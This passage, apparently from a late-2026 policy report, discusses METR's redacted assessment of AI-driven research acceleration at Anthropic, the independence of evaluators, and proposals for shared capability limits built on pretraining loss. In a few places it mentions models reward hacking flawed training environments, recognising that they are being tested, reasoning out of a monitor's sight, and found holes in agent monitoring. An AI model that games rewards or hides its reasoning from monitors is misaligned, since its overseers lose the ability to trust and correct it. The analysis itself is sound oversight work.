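METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

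Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It cut estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion, so the 6% figure has no outside confirmation.

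Even so, METR's access revealed more than Anthropic had published. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

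The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

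Doubling the pace of progress would require speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

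Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(L × C), where L is labour and C is experimental compute. With C unchanged, discovering algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra estimates that the increase needed today is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

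Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The match is weak evidence because it relies on self-reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that risk was low. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic's calculation in April also implied that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, so a gain of 12 times would be far too small to do that.

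### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

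The two companies' results may both be right, because AI could be helping one company more than the other. But the companies probably measured different things. Each used its own index, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. Also, if Google's estimate were about as uncertain as METR's, the interval around a speed-up of 1.2 would reach down to about 0.95, so Google could reasonably report no significant change.

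Their figures on automation are even harder to compare. Google said about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so about 12% did not. That looks low beside the 26% of research work that Claude leads at Anthropic, but high beside the 0% that it does fully autonomously. The figures also cover different work, since research involves much more than changing code.

Google's account has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", November 2026). He may have been describing newer models or using a looser standard than the October report. An outside evaluator could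 check by scoring both companies' released and internal models on the same benchmarks, dating each model by when its training finished, and comparing the same two periods.

### What evaluators should be allowed to see and publish

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

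The terms of such arrangements are in dispute. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. They want companies to accept at least these five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The company does not own them, has no other significant business with them and does not make payment depend on their findings.
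- Several organisations with different expertise take part and can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and purpose.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

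The condition on redactions makes an exception for critical interests in intellectual property, and Anthropic could argue that estimates of its algorithmic progress qualify. A company could therefore accept the Forum's conditions and still remove, at least for a time, much of the evidence that METR found most useful.

METR's terms have varied from project to project. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. The November assessment had better terms and far more redactions. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide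 to a company's openness, since a company that shares little with evaluators has little to redact from their reports.

#### Secrecy and its costs

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic described the redactions to METR's report as protecting information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, because publishing that information could speed up the progress the report was meant to warn about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

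*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices, and outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the quality of the evaluators' work. Cotra thinks that verifying companies' safety claims is premature because most are too vague to confirm or disprove, and would rather evaluators produced new evidence.

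Cotra's case is strongest for evidence about safety practices, such as how a company monitors its agents, because competitors who copied those practices would become safer. It is weaker for the algorithmic details that Anthropic withheld. For those, a second evaluator could read the same unredacted evidence as METR and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. The public would learn whether the two teams agreed, but not how to train a better model. Anthropic could also publish rounded figures, or release the full ones after a year.

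Access alone doesn't guarantee useful findings, which is the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Access did produce evidence in a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Evaluators who had only read a description of the system might have reported that it covered every agent.

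#### Doubts about the evaluators

Critics also question whether METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

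*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives have similar doubts about evaluators in general. METR has said it takes no funding from leading AI companies. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to testing models. A consultancy might have fewer social ties to AI companies but more commercial ties, which the Forum's conditions also restrict.

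METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, it said the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate to support the company's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. The November finding is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic's chief executive had already called for slower AI development and named AI's role in building new AI as a leading concern. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and no law requires Anthropic to let it back in.

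### Government access before release

Governments could have the authority that private evaluators lack. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

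Little else about the framework is public. Three months after announcing it, the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", November 2026). A White House official told Curi that companies understand what the framework requires. Without more information, outsiders can't judge whether the tests are sound or whether the government treats companies alike.

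Testing a finished model before release doesn't show how much AI contributed to building it. METR needed 11 weeks of internal data and interviews to estimate that. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the same evidence, including METR's full report.

### A checklist for outside assessments

Readers can apply the questions below to any outside assessment of an AI company. The right-hand column applies them to METR's November report.

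| Subject | Questions to ask | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What could the evaluators see and test, and for how long? Did the company withdraw anything? | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews; no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models; one planned check dropped |
| Editorial control | Can the company change the conclusions or stop publication? | METR could share its main conclusions freely; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
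| Redactions | Does the report say what is missing, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it? | Yes; the missing evidence includes most of what METR found most informative |
| Payment and ties | Who paid? Do the evaluators have jobs, shares or relationships at stake? | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models; one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work |
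| Checking by others | Could another team test the main conclusion using the published evidence? | Only in part; the index results are public, but most of the evidence on causes and bottlenecks is not |

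## Agreeing on one measure across companies

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and its main public evidence was an index that Anthropic maintains. Comparing developers, or holding them all to one limit, requires a measure that every company calculates the same way. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before the later stages of training. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures and three objections to using loss as a limit.

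### What loss and perplexity measure

In pretraining, a language model practises predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers then measure its predictions on held-out text, which it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, the loss is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing evenly between two options. *Evaluation*, a chapter of an online tutorial, gives the example of an untrained model that guesses evenly among 248,320 possible tokens and therefore has a perplexity of 248,320.

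The result depends heavily on the text. The tutorial lists a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on Penn Treebank, a collection of news articles, and 1.92 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. It also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. In this invented example, two models read the same 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
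| Perplexity per token | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Loss per byte | 0.50 nats | 0.48 nats |

Model B predicts the text better than model A, even though A has a lower loss per token. B's tokens are longer and each is harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Loss per byte is the fairer measure because the text has the same number of bytes for both models.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who have all worked at OpenAI, replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens per word isn't hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, but it doesn't help if each company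 measures loss on different text.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to compress text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because the better a model predicts text, the less space the text takes to record. In the example above, model A could compress the 1,000 bytes to about 90 and model B to about 87. If new abilities come mainly from better compression, a falling loss should give warning of them, even when nobody has a test for them.

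Pachocki supported the argument with OpenAI's figures, measured on held-out internal code. The German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) lists what he associates with each level.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Current models | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
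| About 0.76 | A newer model | Solutions to long-open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki can't specify |

OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model from November has already reached 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after four months. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half. The recent rate is based on only nine months of data, so the shorter estimate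 is uncertain, but it explains the urgency of the proposal. Pachocki thinks AI research itself could see a burst of breakthroughs like the one in mathematics as early as 2027.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he has not proposed that range as a limit.

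Loss has advantages over benchmarks for this purpose. OpenAI has used the same measure since GPT-3.5, while most benchmarks from that time are saturated. A company can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and so before anyone uses the model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Another METR employee thought it much better than counting training compute alone, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute.

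The curve is hard to interpret. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The table was therefore drawn up in hindsight, and would be stronger evidence if Pachocki had named the abilities first. Mowshowitz also observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

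Some of that flat stretch may come from the measurement, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for this. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95 with no change in the quality of prediction. That rise would cancel out about two years of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's overall shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. The token change before GPT-4o could not explain the steep fall in 2026, though another such change might.

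Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss will always remain. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If the minimum were 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.761 to 0.732 would remove 18% of the avoidable loss. If the minimum were 0.70, the same reduction would remove 48%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

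### Anthropic's curve and three objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. In 机器之心's account, the loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. It was 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and, in November, 0.225 for an internal model, the strongest that Anthropic uses.

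These numbers are far below OpenAI's, but they can't be used to tell which company is ahead. Percentage changes are slightly more informative because they don't depend on the unit. Between March 2023 and November 2026, the loss fell by 28% from Claude 1 to Anthropic's best internal model, and by about 20% from GPT-4 to OpenAI's best internal model. But the companies measured loss on different text, and Anthropic had more room to improve because Claude 1 was weaker than GPT-4.

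Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

#### Progress after pretraining

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can greatly raise capability without lowering pretraining loss. The table compares loss with the scores 机器之心 reported on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the same index scores for the four OpenAI models.

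| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan's example dates from when reasoning models were new, but Anthropic's recent data include a smaller reversal. The August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower index score, though the 1.6-point gap could easily be error.

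The index scores should be compared only with each other. In September, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, well below the 174.6 it now gives Fable 5.1, so it has probably refitted or rescaled the index since then.

METR's analysis agrees with Kaplan's. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly four to ten times as fast as before, but the rise in its models' scores on the capability index has not sped up as much. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability. This is a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's actual wording, which includes "other measurements".

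#### Making the loss look worse

A company under a limit has a reason to make its pretraining loss look high. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate (the size of the updates) at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or use test text formatted differently from the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished model much, because later training can make up the difference. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the company loses almost nothing by raising it. The company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than to catch a change that raises the loss.

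Outsiders raised the same concern before Kaplan did. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman said it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most measures, but agreed that a company could easily game it on a particular dataset if it tried. Both can be right, since a measure that is hard to distort by accident may still be distorted on purpose.

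#### Pushing companies towards reinforcement learning

If a limit covers only pretraining, companies can train smaller base models and put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments. If a model trains hard in an environment with a badly designed reward, it learns to maximize the score instead of doing the intended task. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

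Kaplan also published misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four models that had gone through later training together. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This fits the view that a stronger base model learns good behaviour more easily. But there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

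OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but answers that better pretraining will improve the monitors too. This is only a partial answer, because even a monitor that can judge a model's actions better can't read reasoning that the model never wrote.

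#### The measures Kaplan would add

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and also track the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade oversight, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work still involves people. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, who would test internal models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting some days after finishing a new internal model before using it for capability research, to leave time for testing.

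A limit on index scores would probably constrain Anthropic first. Its public Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and its November internal model 186.3, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. Still, Kaplan's preference for the index does not look like an attempt to protect his own company.

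Training compute, the measure already written into law, works less well than either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to define frontier models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that to train. Stein-Perlman still prefers caps on compute to limits on models. A cap on all the compute a company uses for research could work, because experiments also need compute, but a cap on single training runs would miss many of the best models.

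*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) favors giving at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to developing new models, and to whether monitoring is improving, as to loss. Both are closer to the actual danger but harder to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic shows.

### What companies have already pledged

Neither of the main pledges from autumn 2026 settles which measure to use. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Silva (2026), in *Superintelligence Accord*, describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that its terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are to be internal and external. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as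 telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected Pachocki's proposal to the Accord. He wrote that companies had agreed under the Accord to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals. This is a reasonable use of the Accord, but it leaves the choice of measure open, so an external auditor could check whether a company followed its own testing procedure without learning whether its figures are comparable with other companies' figures.

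The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", November 2026). A signatory could decide that outside testing of a model was not appropriate without breaking its promise. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, so even a precise measurement rule added to the Call would not cover these two major developers.

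### The parts of a workable agreement

An agreement has to guard against companies pushing their scores either up or down. A company wants high scores when it is selling a model and low scores when the model is approaching a limit. Safeguards against cheating on benchmarks mostly address inflated scores.

**Common text and tasks.** Every company should measure loss per byte on the same text, which should include code and cover several languages and subjects. The text should be unpublished because models learn public tests. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which revealed a detail missing from the task. If the text used to measure loss leaked, a company would look closer to the limit, so companies have a reason to keep it private.

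Deliberately poor results are the greater risk. The testers could present the text in several standard formats and use the lowest loss. They could also give every base model the same short finishing run before measuring it, to counter tricks with the learning rate. This would take far less compute than pretraining. A model that doesn't predict tokens one after another may have no comparable loss. In that case, the agreement should rely on the common tasks and require earlier testing of the finished model.

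The text also has to be long enough. Suppose the gap in loss per byte between two models has a standard deviation of 0.02 across documents. The margin of error for the average gap is then about 0.004 with 100 documents and about 0.001 with 1,000. A step like the one from Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's November model, 0.012 on the company's own scale, would be clear with either set. Telling whether a model is just above or just below a limit would require the larger one.

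**A neutral party could run the tests.** A government institute or an independent evaluator could bring the text to each company and run the test on the company's own machines, so the model never leaves. The company might submit an early, weaker version of the model. To prevent this, an embedded evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters when pretraining ends, then check that the company submits that same file for testing and later develops it. Since the company could keep a copy of the text, the neutral party should use each batch only once. It can make results comparable across batches by running a few old models on the new text.

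The neutral party should not depend on the companies for funding or on one government for access. When the White House asked companies to withhold models from Britain's institute for 17 days, an agreement run by that institute alone would have stopped working.

Companies could agree on several measures and a rule for combining them. Suppose the limits were a loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale and an index score of 145. GPT-4.5 would cross only the loss limit, and o3 only the index limit. Both models would trigger a response if crossing one limit were enough, but neither would if a model had to cross both.

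The stricter rule produces more false alarms. With four independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 19% of harmless models would set off at least one. A sensible compromise is for one crossing to trigger an outside review and two to trigger the agreed pause. If a model has a surprisingly high loss for its index score, reviewers should first check whether the loss was manipulated, since the index is harder to distort. Heavy use of reinforcement learning could also explain the gap, and reviewers would want to know about that too.

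Stein-Perlman notes that a company waiting below a limit on models can keep improving its methods, then advance suddenly when the limit rises. Kaplan makes a similar point about limits on pretraining. An agreement could track this progress by measuring how much compute a company needs to reach a fixed loss in small test runs. If the amount fell to a quarter during a six-month pause, the company's methods would be four times as efficient at that scale, even though it had released nothing new. A company could leave its best methods out of the test runs, so an embedded evaluator would have to compare the methods in those runs with the ones its researchers use.

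**Rules for revision and disputes.** The measures have to change over time, because tasks saturate and researchers may learn more about how low loss can go. But a company close to a limit might suddenly find fault with the measure. Revisions should therefore take effect on fixed dates, after the neutral party has run the old and new versions on the same models, and should not apply to a model already in training. If a company disputes a result, a second team should repeat the test within a set period, perhaps 30 days. The original result should stand in the meantime, so that a company can't gain time by objecting.

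Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The neutral party could keep the exact figures private and publish only a range for each model and whether the model has crossed a limit. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their curves, the losses may be less sensitive than they seemed. The compute behind each model, the training methods and the results of the small test runs need more protection. But secrecy could hide careless work by the neutral party, so a second evaluator should have access to the full record.

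### When a company stays out

A company that refuses to join still leaves some evidence, depending on what it releases.

| Part of the agreement | What remains possible for a company outside it |
|---|---|
| Common text | Anyone can measure the loss if the company publishes its base model's parameters, but not if it keeps them private |
| Common tasks | Evaluators can test public models as customers, if the terms of service allow it |
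| Neutral party | It cannot see internal models, which may be months ahead |
| Several measures | Capability index for public models only; no reliable figure for the speed-up of research |
| Revision and disputes | The company has no duty to accept a result, but can point out errors in public |
| Secrets | It gives up nothing and can study whatever members publish |

The last row is a good reason to publish ranges instead of exact figures. The gap in evidence on internal models is more serious, because a company outside the agreement could pass a limit months before anyone else knew. Governments could require participation. The White House is considering turning the Accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. US rules would not bind developers in China, but some of those developers publish their models' parameters, so outsiders can at least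 test the models.

Some companies might never join unless members can ask for a limit to be lifted once an outsider's public model has clearly passed it. But a clause allowing this could let a single lucky score end the pause for everyone. Suppose the limit is an index score of 180 and the standard error of a score is 2 points. If the clause required a score of at least 184, an outsider whose true score was 180 would trigger it only about 2% of the time. The neutral party should also repeat the test on new tasks before members resume, because an outsider that wanted the pause to end could train its model to score well on the index.
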